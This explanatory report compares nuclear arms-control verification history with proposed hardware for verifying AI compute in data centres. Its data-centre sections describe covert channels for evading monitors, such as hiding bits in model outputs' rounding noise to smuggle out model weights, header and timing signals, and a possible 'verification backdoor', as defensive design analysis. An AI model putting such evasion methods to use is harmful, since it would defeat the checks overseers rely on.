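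Even after both sides have approved a device, whichever side last had it alone could have changed it. Under New START, an inspecting country that supplied its own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days in advance. The host could then spend eight hours examining it and taking it partly apart with an inspector present, and the host kept it between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the treaty's authentication procedures as rather limited, largely because the measurements revealed so little. Measuring warheads directly would require stricter procedures.

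Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that after thirty years of research, no system had satisfied both the host, who must allow measurements of classified objects, and the inspector, who must be highly confident in the results. The inspector might also want to examine the device after the measurement, when the host has most reason to refuse.

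### What publication adds

The rival's engineers can inspect a published design and build their own copy from parts they buy themselves. They can then use differential fuzz testing, which means feeding the same random inputs to the copy and the original and looking for differences.

Publication also lets people outside the agreement help. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a cheap radiation detector called the IBX. Its designers wanted other groups to adapt it and compare their results, and did not intend it for real inspections. Its software was open source, but Kütt and Glaser, who worked on it, point out that its processor and circuit board were proprietary.

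A published design shows what a device should contain, but not whether a particular device matches it. Random selection can help check that. Suppose the builder supplies ten devices, and the other side picks one at random for the inspection and takes the other nine apart. If the builder rigged one device, there is a 90% chance that the other side will take it apart and a 10% chance that it will be used. The nine dismantled devices have never measured anything secret, so the prover has no reason to object. Random selection won't reveal a flaw that all ten share and nobody recognizes. Publication helps expose flaws in the design, so the two methods work best together.

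### The UK-Norway information barrier

An information barrier processes secret measurements and shows only a simple result, such as pass or fail. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began developing one together in 2007. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, the engineers had to design the system without discussing weapon secrets.

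In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom describe a portable, battery-powered device that measures gamma rays from plutonium. It calculates the ratio of two isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, but reports only whether the ratio exceeds an agreed threshold, because a host might regard the exact ratio as secret. In 2012 the team tested the device on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland, in front of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency. The team then improved the device's accuracy and tested it again on standard samples in 2014.

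The team wrote the software twice to see which version would be easier to authenticate. One version used Ada, which is fairly easy to read. But a program called a compiler has to translate Ada for the chip, so the inspector has to trust the compiler too. The other version used assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to what the chip runs. According to Kütt and Glaser, the project made the software and circuit diagrams freely available on its website.

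Both sides still have to trust the commercial microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) that processes the data. They have to guard the device after checking it, and Norway and the United Kingdom describe both steps as elaborate and time-consuming. The device also can't show that the object in front of it came from a real warhead.

Secrecy about a device's surroundings can undermine trust in the device even when its design is public. In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons laboratory, the hosts would not explain how they had built the storage containers, so the Norwegian inspectors couldn't judge whether someone could defeat their seals or fool a detector. A network tap with a fully published design would have the same weakness in a data center whose owner kept the wiring plan secret.

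After eight years of work, the two governments still called the device a research tool and warned that using it in the field would be challenging. The project shows that two countries can design such a tool together, but because these two are allies, it doesn't show that rivals would accept it.

### A processor too simple to hide much

Kütt and Glaser found that most earlier teams had praised simplicity without achieving it. One American system used five computers, and a later version ran a form of Windows XP. Their prototype is an Apple IIe home computer with a 6502 processor, a chip designed in the 1970s.

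The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions, so it has little room for a hidden function. Its designers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they are very unlikely to have sabotaged it for that purpose. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a large working copy out of separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser think there may be no processor that is better understood at that level.

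The prototype compares an object's radiation with a template, a record of the radiation from an object that both sides accept as genuine. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes a little over two minutes at a typical rate of 2,000 per second, and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)²/Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i and Tᵢ is the count in the template. If the template has 100 counts in a bin and the device records 110, that bin adds 1 to the total. A reading of 150 would add 25. The object passes if the total is below a limit that the parties have negotiated.

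The old processor doesn't remove every need for trust. Kütt and Glaser had to add two new circuit boards, including a ready-made power module, which they say engineers could replace with simpler parts. The template contains secret information, so the parties have to store it safely. The prototype can also save measurements on a floppy disk, which was useful for testing, but a host would want proof that the final version couldn't do it. A cheat might put a modern chip in an old-looking case, although inspectors could open a random sample of chips and compare them with the published photographs.

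A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a US national laboratory has instead tried to eliminate the digital electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of concept that counts neutrons only in chosen energy ranges. It uses a few large analog parts, which should make it much easier to authenticate and certify than a digital system.

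Neither approach can be moved to a data center unchanged. A common data center connection carries 100 gigabits, or 12.5 billion bytes, per second. The 6502 in the prototype runs at a million cycles per second, so even if it could handle one byte per cycle, it would be 12,500 times too slow.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues accept that AI verification needs fast modern chips. They cite a 2026 survey that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur could, for example, change the chemical makeup of a few transistors. Their proposed Secure Gateway Device therefore has no processor that both sides must trust. Each side relies on its own processors and checks what the other side's processors send.

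The device would sit where a data center connects to the outside world. It would handle outgoing traffic as follows:

1. Each side's random number generator chooses a number and commits to it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them.
2. A component called an active warden intercepts each packet of data. It overwrites the parts of the packet's header in which the prover could hide a message, using the joint random numbers or fixed values. It then sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals little.
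3. A processor that the verifier relies on computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends them to the verifier along a dedicated optical fiber.
4. A passive optical splitter, which contains no electronics, gives the prover a copy of this signal. The prover can confirm that it contains the correct hashes and nothing else.
5. The prover's own equipment adjusts the timing of the hashes, so that the verifier's processor can't use the timing to send secrets. With another splitter, the verifier can check that the prover hasn't altered the hashes.

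The joint random numbers are needed because some header fields must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection. If one side chose the numbers alone, it could use them to send a coded message. Suppose the prover chooses 0110 and the verifier chooses 1011. The device writes 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. If the prover could see 1011 before choosing, it could produce any result it liked. Both sides therefore commit to their numbers before seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one of them chooses at random.

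Both sides must still trust the splitters and other optical parts, but these contain no software and are simple enough to examine. The bigger assumption is that all communication passes through the device. A prover that controls the building might send signals by radio, through the power lines or by changing the temperature. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to physical monitoring.

The prover could also hide information in the AI model's answers. The verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences when it repeats a job, and a prover could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the prover could hide 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is a worst case, in which the data center runs at full capacity and the prover controls every answer. Faked hardware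 failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

Making the calculations repeat exactly would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues note that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published code that does this for one of its large models, supposedly with little loss of speed. DeepSeek did not need an agreement with anyone to publish it, and engineers on either side can now use it.

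Nobody has yet shown that the whole gateway works. Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also want specialists in cyber and physical security to attack the design. They published the design before building the device, so a rival's engineers can object while it is still easy to change.

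### The case against openness

Cheats can learn from a published design what they have to defeat, which weakens some methods more than others. The Secure Gateway Device and random spot checks don't depend on secrecy, except about which records the verifier will draw. Identifying a data center's work from its power use is more vulnerable. IFP cites early evidence that this may be trivial if the owner isn't trying to disguise the work, but an owner who knows which signs the verifier looks for can try to fake them.

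Whether publication makes a tool safer depends on who studies it. Suppose a design has one serious flaw. If the design stays secret, a cheat has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and the builder has a 30% chance of finding and fixing it before anyone uses the tool. The chance that the cheat can exploit the flaw is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. If publication raises the cheat's chance of finding it to 70% but friendly reviewers find and fix it 80% of the time, the risk falls to 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. If the reviewers succeed only 40% of the time, the risk rises to 42%. With these numbers, publication helps only if reviewers succeed more than half the time. In a field with perhaps 15 full-time engineers, builders can't assume that anyone will look, so they may have to pay for reviews as well as publish.

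Publication could also reveal hardware secrets or help somebody build more powerful AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines these dangers in four areas of research: verification, shared protocols such as safety standards, infrastructure such as shared computers, and methods for evaluating AI models. It concludes that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on the other two, but it doesn't advise against trying any of them. The table gives the paper's reasoning on verification.

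| Risk | Why it may be small for verification | Where it could still arise |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI for everyone | Confirming how much computing a training run used doesn't improve the model | Mathematical checks could reveal properties that the developers didn't know about |
| Helping a rival catch up | The parties can limit checks to claims whose content they already know | The same mathematical checks |
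| Exposing secrets | Some designs don't depend on the details of the AI chips | Security features in chips require deep knowledge of the hardware, and inspectors may see a site's security systems |
| Giving a rival an opportunity for harm | With open development and rewards for finding faults, outsiders are more likely to notice sabotage | A rival could insert a "verification backdoor" that lets it fake compliance |

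These are judgments about types of research, not experimental results, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits of working on each area. They also studied cooperation rather than publication. A partner in a joint project may gain access to laboratories and equipment, whereas a reader gets only the documents. But a government that publishes a paper can't choose its readers the way it chooses partners.

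Their analysis favors equipment outside the AI chips. A team can publish the full design of a network tap without explaining how anyone's chips work, which would be much harder for a security feature built into an advanced chip. Owners will still want to protect details of their networks, as the British hosts did with their containers.

### One side first, or both from the start

A government that builds a tool alone can start at once, but its rival may not trust the result. To save time, IFP accepts that risk for its proposed American consortium. It gives three reasons for involving the government: to bring competing AI companies together, to identify which claims future agreements will need to check, and to build confidence that the technology can work. The second reason is only partly convincing, since the American government can't know what the Chinese government will want to check unless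 it asks. IFP does recommend that the two governments use their AI dialogue to discuss which technologies they would use and in what circumstances.

The alternative is for rivals to design the tool together. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded from their project that joint design can help both sides trust a device, and that it should start with a detailed specification both sides agree on. They also warned that a tool built for no particular treaty may be hard to use in practice. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue for cooperating on the lowest layers of a system, because trust in everything else depends on them. A jointly designed tool is also more likely to work with both sides' equipment. But a joint project takes time to set up, either side can delay it, and each gets a chance to insert a backdoor.

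The table compares three approaches, using invented figures in years.

| Approach | Setting up | Building | Rival's review afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side builds in secret, then publishes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One side builds and publishes at each stage | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Both sides design it together | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Publishing at each stage is fastest here because the rival can study the design while the builder is still working on it. But the rival may reject the finished tool. If a rejection meant spending another three years on a new tool, joint design would be faster on average than secret development if the chance of rejection was above one in six. It would be faster on average than publishing at each stage only if that chance was above one half.

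The comparison also assumes that the rival is willing to take part now. Suppose it won't review a design or join a project until year 5. A tool that one side has already built would be ready for both in year 7, after a full two-year review, while a joint project would not be ready until the middle of year 9. Joint design requires some political willingness before work begins, which is its main disadvantage when governments are still arranging talks.

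Researchers don't always have to wait for their governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other pair of countries. An unofficial meeting of Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a possible area for cooperation. Such groups could review one side's published designs, and perhaps suggest changes, years before the governments agreed to a joint project, though they couldn't commit either government to accept the result.

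### What to publish, and when

A builder can publish in stages. The suggested order in the table would give a rival time to respond without revealing more than necessary.

| Material | When to publish | What a rival can do with it | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Before building starts | Object to the approach or propose another | Very little |
| Designs and parts lists | Before choosing the final hardware | Build a copy and look for hidden functions | Plans of real sites and details of secret chips |
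| Code | With the first working prototype | Confirm that the device runs the published program | Secret keys |
| Test results | After each round of tests, including failures | Repeat the tests and check the error rates | Customers' data |
| Attack findings | To every party at once, and to the public after a repair | Fix its own copies | Details of flaws that nobody can fix yet |

States have shared the principles behind a technology with rivals before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Sharing the principle was enough because the Soviet Union could install such devices on its own weapons without trusting American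 equipment. With a verification tool, a rival has to rely on the particular device the other side is using, so it also needs that device's designs and code.

Publishing code can raise legal problems because American export controls cover some software, including certain kinds of encryption. Test results are easier to share. Kütt and Glaser put their radiation measurements online, so anyone can check their calculations without an Apple IIe.

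Findings about how to attack a tool may be the hardest to obtain. A government that discovers how to fool the tool has a reason to keep quiet, because it might want to cheat later or suspect that its rival will. It might also report minor flaws and keep the most useful one secret. Bucknall and colleagues suggest open development with rewards, which could reduce this problem by attracting independent researchers, who gain more from reporting a flaw than from hiding it. A government could still outbid the reward, so the sponsors would have to pay well, and the parties would have to assume that some flaws remain secret.

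## Demonstrations, from nuclear test monitoring to data centers

A rival's engineers can find faults in a published design, but they can't tell from documents whether the device will work in a foreign building or whether the building's owner will let them in. Finding out requires someone to install the device and let others watch. The conclusions others can draw from a demonstration depend largely on who had to agree to it.

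| Demonstration | Who must consent | Doubt it can remove | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the builder's own site | The owner of the site | Whether the equipment works, and what it costs | Whether the builder staged the result |
| Private exchange across borders | Both hosts, and governments that issue visas and export licenses | Whether a rival will admit outsiders at all | Whether either government will accept a binding rule |
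| Official joint experiment | Both governments | Whether each side's method works at the other's site | Whether it would catch a determined cheat |
| Adversarial trial | The owner of the site and the attackers | Whether skilled people can defeat the tool | Attacks that nobody tried |

Britain needed no foreign permission for its mock inspections around 1990, but this also meant the inspections gave no evidence of what another country would let an inspector see.

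From 1974 to 1990, the dispute over underground nuclear tests included a private exchange and an official joint experiment. It also shows what can happen when a government keeps asking for more proof.

### A treaty that waited for the Senate

On 3 July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the United States raised the offer overnight because the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily have monitored any of the three limits, so the choice probably had more to do with the American weapons program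 than with verification.

From 1976, both governments said they were keeping to the limit. That year they also signed a companion treaty on explosions for purposes such as excavation. But the Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990. President Jimmy Carter set them aside to pursue a complete ban. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban and accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the limit.

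The delay in ratifying the treaty made the tests harder to measure. After ratification, each side was supposed to give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests in each testing area, which both could have used to calibrate their instruments. Because the United States had not ratified the treaty, the exchange didn't happen until June 1988. In the meantime, American officials cited uncertainty about Soviet yields as a reason not to ratify.

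### From a seismic wave to a yield

Stations around the world can easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion. Measuring its yield takes two steps:

1. Each station measures the size of the first waves to arrive, and analysts average the results into a magnitude, M.
2. They solve M = A + B log q + bias correction for q, the yield in kilotons. The constants A and B come from past explosions of known yield.

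The United States had worked out its constants from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet test sites does. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks larger than an identical one in Nevada unless analysts correct for the difference.

American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. A 1965 test on an Alaskan island had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

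In 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring center agreed that Soviet tests needed a correction. It recommended only about half of what the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure it didn't underestimate their yields. Since magnitude depends on the logarithm of yield, applying half the right correction reduces the factor by which yield is overestimated to its square root. If Kazakhstan had differed from Nevada as much as the Alaskan island did (assumed only for illustration), a legal 100-kiloton test would have looked like 375 kilotons without a correction and 194 with half of one.

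Van der Vink and Paine blame this undersized correction for the US government's accusations from 1981 to 1990. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but the excess was within random error.

Random error in the seismic estimates was a separate problem. Officials described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country held 20 tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about ten would appear to exceed it, and about five would appear larger than 190 kilotons.

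Combining several types of wave reduces the error. If Z independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of two, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2 raised to the power 1/√Z, or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Some of the additional waves are easier to record from stations inside the testing country.

Defense officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. That was fair if analysts knew nothing else about the test, but 300 was at the upper end of the plausible range. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or below, and about the same chance of registering as more than 600, and a government planning to cheat could not control whether the error would be low or high.

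### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but President Reagan declined. That October, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group place seismometers around its main test site, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Moscow was therefore willing to admit foreign instruments before anyone had demonstrated them.

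The American partner was the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. Its physicist Thomas Cochran proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that they jointly run stations around the main test sites of both countries. The two organizations signed an agreement in Moscow on 28 May 1986.

Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, says that the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) raised about $1 million in three weeks and got a US export license in just over a week. It borrowed most of its first instruments from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The first station opened on 9 July, 42 days after the signing, and three were open by the end of August, each about 200 kilometers from the test site. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the group's first-year costs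 at $2.4 million, roughly $7 million in today's money.

The exchange was private in that no government was a party to it, but the Soviet Communist Party's leadership formally approved the project on the day the first station opened. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) also instructed the party's propaganda department to publicize the project, including with a television report from a station.

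Participants disagree about how much official support Velikhov had when he signed. Cochran says that the Soviet government had approved the basic idea by 28 May. Christopher Paine, then a congressional aide, recalls in an interview published by Columbia University's AC4 (*Christopher Paine Oral History*) that Velikhov hadn't cleared the agreement with Gorbachev or the Politburo.

When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off the stations' instruments around every test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal them, and another came the day after. Getting the scientists back to restart the instruments took so long that the stations were off about half the time during the first weeks.

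Because the monitoring stations were switched off during Soviet tests, the project could not directly measure the tests whose size was in dispute. Cochran replied that the project's main purpose was to show that such stations could detect secret tests, and that the NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests. But if a real agreement let a host country switch off the monitors, that country could try to hide a small explosion while they were off.

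The stations could still help with the geological correction. Seismic waves traveling from Nevada to Kazakhstan pass through the same rock as those traveling the other way, so recordings of American tests showed how much that rock weakened the waves. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

In September 1987 the team set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet test site. Cochran (1989), in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, says the explosions were meant to test the stations' sensitivity, study how high-frequency waves traveled, and compare chemical explosions with nuclear ones and earthquakes.

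The American half of the exchange went less smoothly. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose sites in Nevada. The United States had long complained about Soviet secrecy, but the Reagan administration would not let the seismologists visit the sites unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. The Soviet government refused, so the administration allowed them only seven days in the country. The two teams met in California and chose the sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps.

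But the administration was divided. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticized the project, while the Natural Resources Defense Council reported quiet help from inside the executive branch.

The demonstration had its clearest political effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Paine, who worked for the measure's sponsor, had put a display about the stations in the lobby that members passed through on their way to vote. This was the first binding moratorium on testing that the House had passed, but the House dropped it in negotiations with the Senate that October.

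### The official experiment of 1988

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield.

The administration had a reasonable case for CORRTEX. The method didn't depend on how rock thousands of kilometers away carried seismic waves, and it would bring American observers to the Soviet test site. In 1986 officials predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons, if the surrounding rock resembled rock where the United States had already tested.

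The method had its own sources of error. At around 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by one meter could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Soviet experts argued that a host could mislead the visitors about the position of the bomb or the properties of the rock. CORRTEX also couldn't detect a secret test, because the second hole had to be prepared in advance, so it couldn't be used to police a complete ban.

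In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods.

Moscow had also objected that the Americans could use such close access to spy. It dropped that objection before the Washington summit of December 1987, where the two governments agreed to joint experiments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, each side could measure explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site. If the measurements proved accurate, the two governments would add the methods to the treaties, and the monitoring side would choose which to use.

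The Joint Verification Experiment began in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and continued at the Soviet site in September. In a statement that day, the White House called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available and said the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

Van der Vink and Paine cite a Washington Post report that CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have meant the United States had violated the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons. The State Department declared the test within the limit.

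CORRTEX's readings were 11% to 16% above the Soviet figure, well within its claimed accuracy. But American officials were now treating a reading above 150 kilotons as measurement error, after years of citing such readings as evidence that the Soviet Union was probably cheating.

Paine later said that the experiment had shown seismic estimates to be more accurate than CORRTEX, but the published figures for one explosion can't establish that. The US government made the claim harder to check by refusing, apparently against Soviet wishes, to release its data on the Soviet test.

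After the experiment, negotiators agreed on detailed new monitoring rules. On 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously consented to both treaties, 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first.

### When the demand for proof moves

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to tighter limits was that several US administrations did not want to stop testing, and that officials exaggerated technical doubts to gain time. They cite a series of episodes in which progress stalled even after somebody met a demand for evidence.

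| What American officials asked for | How somebody met or offered to meet it | What the US government did next |
|---|---|---|
| A seismic station inside the Soviet Union, 1979 | Moscow accepted the American proposal | Said it could not supply the equipment, because of export controls imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan |
| Data from Soviet territory, 1987 | Members of Congress proposed 12 stations, and Moscow seemed willing | Rejected the stations while criticizing seismologists for having no such data |
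| A more accurate method than seismology, 1988 | A congressional study found that calibrated seismic methods would be comparable to CORRTEX | Called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when asked |
| New verification rules for the 1974 and 1976 treaties | Moscow agreed to them | Said an undefined period of implementation had to come before any further limits |

The standard of accuracy had also risen. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Nixon and Ford administrations considered a factor of two good enough. At the higher confidence level used later, that accuracy was closer to a factor of 2.5. The Los Angeles Times, however, reported in 1987 that the Ford, Carter and Reagan administrations had all doubted that they could tell whether a test was over the limit.

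Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials valued CORRTEX for its limitations. They thought that the more time the two sides spent on a method irrelevant to a complete test ban, the easier it would be to resist one. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* something similar.

Both authors had a stake in the argument. Paine worked for the NRDC when the article appeared, after years of promoting a test ban in Congress. Gregory van der Vink worked for IRIS, a university consortium that was installing seismic stations in the former Soviet Union. Much of the history of the private project also comes from Cochran, who ran it. Gaffney's statement is harder to discount on those grounds because he opposed a test ban.

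A government can also have good reasons to change its demands. Pentagon officials argued that most Soviet long-range missile warheads now had yields of about 500 kilotons, much smaller than in 1974, so an illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons had become more useful. The export controls of 1980 delayed a seismic station, but they were a response to an invasion.

The administration was also open about wanting to keep testing. The statement in the Reagan Library says that the United States must continue to test for as long as it relies on nuclear weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* argued that the country needed to test warheads for use against hardened Soviet missile silos. It quoted Perle's view that creating doubt about whether the weapons worked would "be an insane way to seek nuclear disarmament". The foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported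 skeptics' view that the 150-kiloton limit was both unverifiable and undesirable. An official could sincerely hold both objections, and better instruments would have addressed only the one about verification.

The two treaties support this reading. Once Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring, the administration supported ratifying a limit that let American testing continue. It still opposed a complete ban, which would have ended testing it valued. Under the acceptance condition described earlier, the experiment could reduce doubt about Soviet restraint, but not what the United States would give up by restraining itself.

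Refusing a tool after a successful demonstration can therefore be evidence that a government's technical doubts are a pretext. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that outsiders think the doubts are equally likely to be sincere or a pretext. After a good demonstration, a sincere government would accept the tool with a probability of 60%, and one using a pretext would accept it with a probability of 10%. If the government refuses, the chance that its doubts are a pretext rises from 50% to 69%. One refusal isn't proof, because even a sincere government refuses 40% of the time in this example.

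### What the demonstrations changed

Several assessments credit the scientists with influence. According to a review in *Physics Today*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in his book *Unarmed Forces* that transnational scientists' movements affected policy in both countries. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) concludes that the project broke the deadlock in the negotiations and that the United States had wrongly accused the Soviet Union. Amramina and Pilipenko were both at the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow, which had supplied the Soviet team.

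Participants von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) are more restrained about the timing in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. They say that Soviet openness had a dramatic effect in the House, but that it took another six years to find enough support in the Senate for a law to stop American testing. The law also required the government to start negotiating a complete ban.

The project's effects are hard to separate from Gorbachev's. His moratorium and Velikhov's offer both came before the first station, so the same change in Moscow may have produced both the project and the later agreements. In 1989, accidental releases of radioactive material also started a protest movement in Kazakhstan that helped close the test site there. Neither the change in Moscow nor the protests required better seismology.

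The exchange probably had three effects. It gave members of Congress evidence that the Soviet government would admit foreign instruments, and many of them voted accordingly within weeks. It produced data on the geology under the Soviet test site. It also gave other scientists a precedent. In April 1988, the US Geological Survey and the IRIS consortium agreed with the Soviet Academy on a longer program that planned about 20 stations across Soviet territory.

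Paine considered the official experiment an attempt by the administration to take over the work and steer it toward continued testing. His interviewer, Jeffrey Hughes, pointed out that it also brought the two countries' weapons scientists together. One of the Soviet scientists, Victor Mikhailov, later became Russia's minister of atomic energy and was involved in a deal to turn uranium from warheads into reactor fuel. In terms of the earlier timing model, the private project may have made the House willing sooner, but a complete ban also needed the president and the Senate.

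Another experiment shows that such tools can be used outside an agreement. American negotiators had refused to discuss limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, saying that nobody could distinguish them from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. On 5 July 1989, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy brought radiation detectors to a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear missile in the Black Sea. A detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from the warhead from up to 70 meters away. According to von Hippel and colleagues, Soviet physicists later disclosed that their country had also flown the system over American ships. The chief scientist of a Soviet weapons laboratory had opposed the experiment because he feared it would reveal his own secrets.

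### Pilots in data centers

Current AI projects have produced much less public evidence than the nuclear ones had by 1988. Amodo is installing network taps and software for rechecking computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. This test on the builder's own equipment can show whether the taps keep up with the traffic, how much they slow the machines down and how often honest work fails the check. But it can't show a rival whether the builder could fool the system.

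Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of Nvidia H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team is trying to defeat the equipment. Under the arrangement Amodo describes, the red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This addresses a weakness of most pilots, in which the inventor decides what counts as a fair attack. A foreign government might still suspect that the red team would keep its best attack secret.

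Amodo describes both projects as work in progress and gives no results. The projects show that people are building and attacking such systems, but not yet that the systems work. Useful results would include how many disguised training runs the system detected, how often it wrongly flagged an honest operator, and how much time and information the attackers had.

In a different kind of demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined tested mutual privacy with the UK's AI Security Institute and the American company Anthropic. According to Harack, the parties could inspect the code together before the system ran it on private data from more than one organization, without showing either side the other's data. A government testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons, for example, may need to keep its questions secret while the developer protects the model.

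Harack thinks this approach could be used on a large scale today, which may be right for companies and regulators that want to cooperate. But the demonstration is better evidence that two friendly parties can protect their secrets than that either could catch the other cheating. All three participants wanted it to succeed, and Harack mentions no error rates or attempts to break the system in his short account.

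Two proposals from IFP would test more:

- A pilot data center would show whether taps, meters and other components work together at an acceptable cost while running advanced AI models. US intelligence agencies and other expert attackers would look for ways around them.
- The adversarial contest described earlier would use mock agreements based on rules that companies and governments might want. Teams could put their devices on one another's clusters if both agreed.

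The second proposal would resemble a real agreement more closely because each team would have to decide how much access to give a competitor. IFP suggests that national AI institutes, such as the American and British ones, could take part. If every team came from an allied country, the contest would not show whether a Chinese operator would accept the devices.

No project described here has yet placed a verification device from one of the two main AI rivals in the other's data center. The stations in the seismic exchange were easier to place because they stood far from anything secret. Network taps, like the CORRTEX cable ten meters from the bomb, sit close to secrets. The Soviet government accepted that cable only through an official agreement.

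A private group could begin with something less sensitive. An American and a Chinese university might each build a tap and install it on the other's small research cluster, which would run only models that anyone can download. Each side would have little to lose, and the engineers would find out whether their devices worked on unfamiliar equipment. Export controls or visa rules could still stop the exchange, as they obstructed the seismologists. It also wouldn't show what either government would allow in its most advanced data centers.

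The participants could write down beforehand what would count as success, which would make it harder to demand more proof afterward. The December 1987 agreement did this in general terms by stating that accurate methods would become part of the treaties. For an AI trial, the parties might require a device to catch 95% of disguised training runs within a month, with no more than one false alarm a year, after attackers had studied the full design for six months. A government that rejected a device that met this standard would have to explain its other objections.

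A fixed standard can become outdated, though. If somebody discovered a new way to hide a training run, a government would be right to ask for another test even if the device had passed the first. So the parties would also need to agree on what kind of discovery justified a retest and who would decide whether a discovery qualified.
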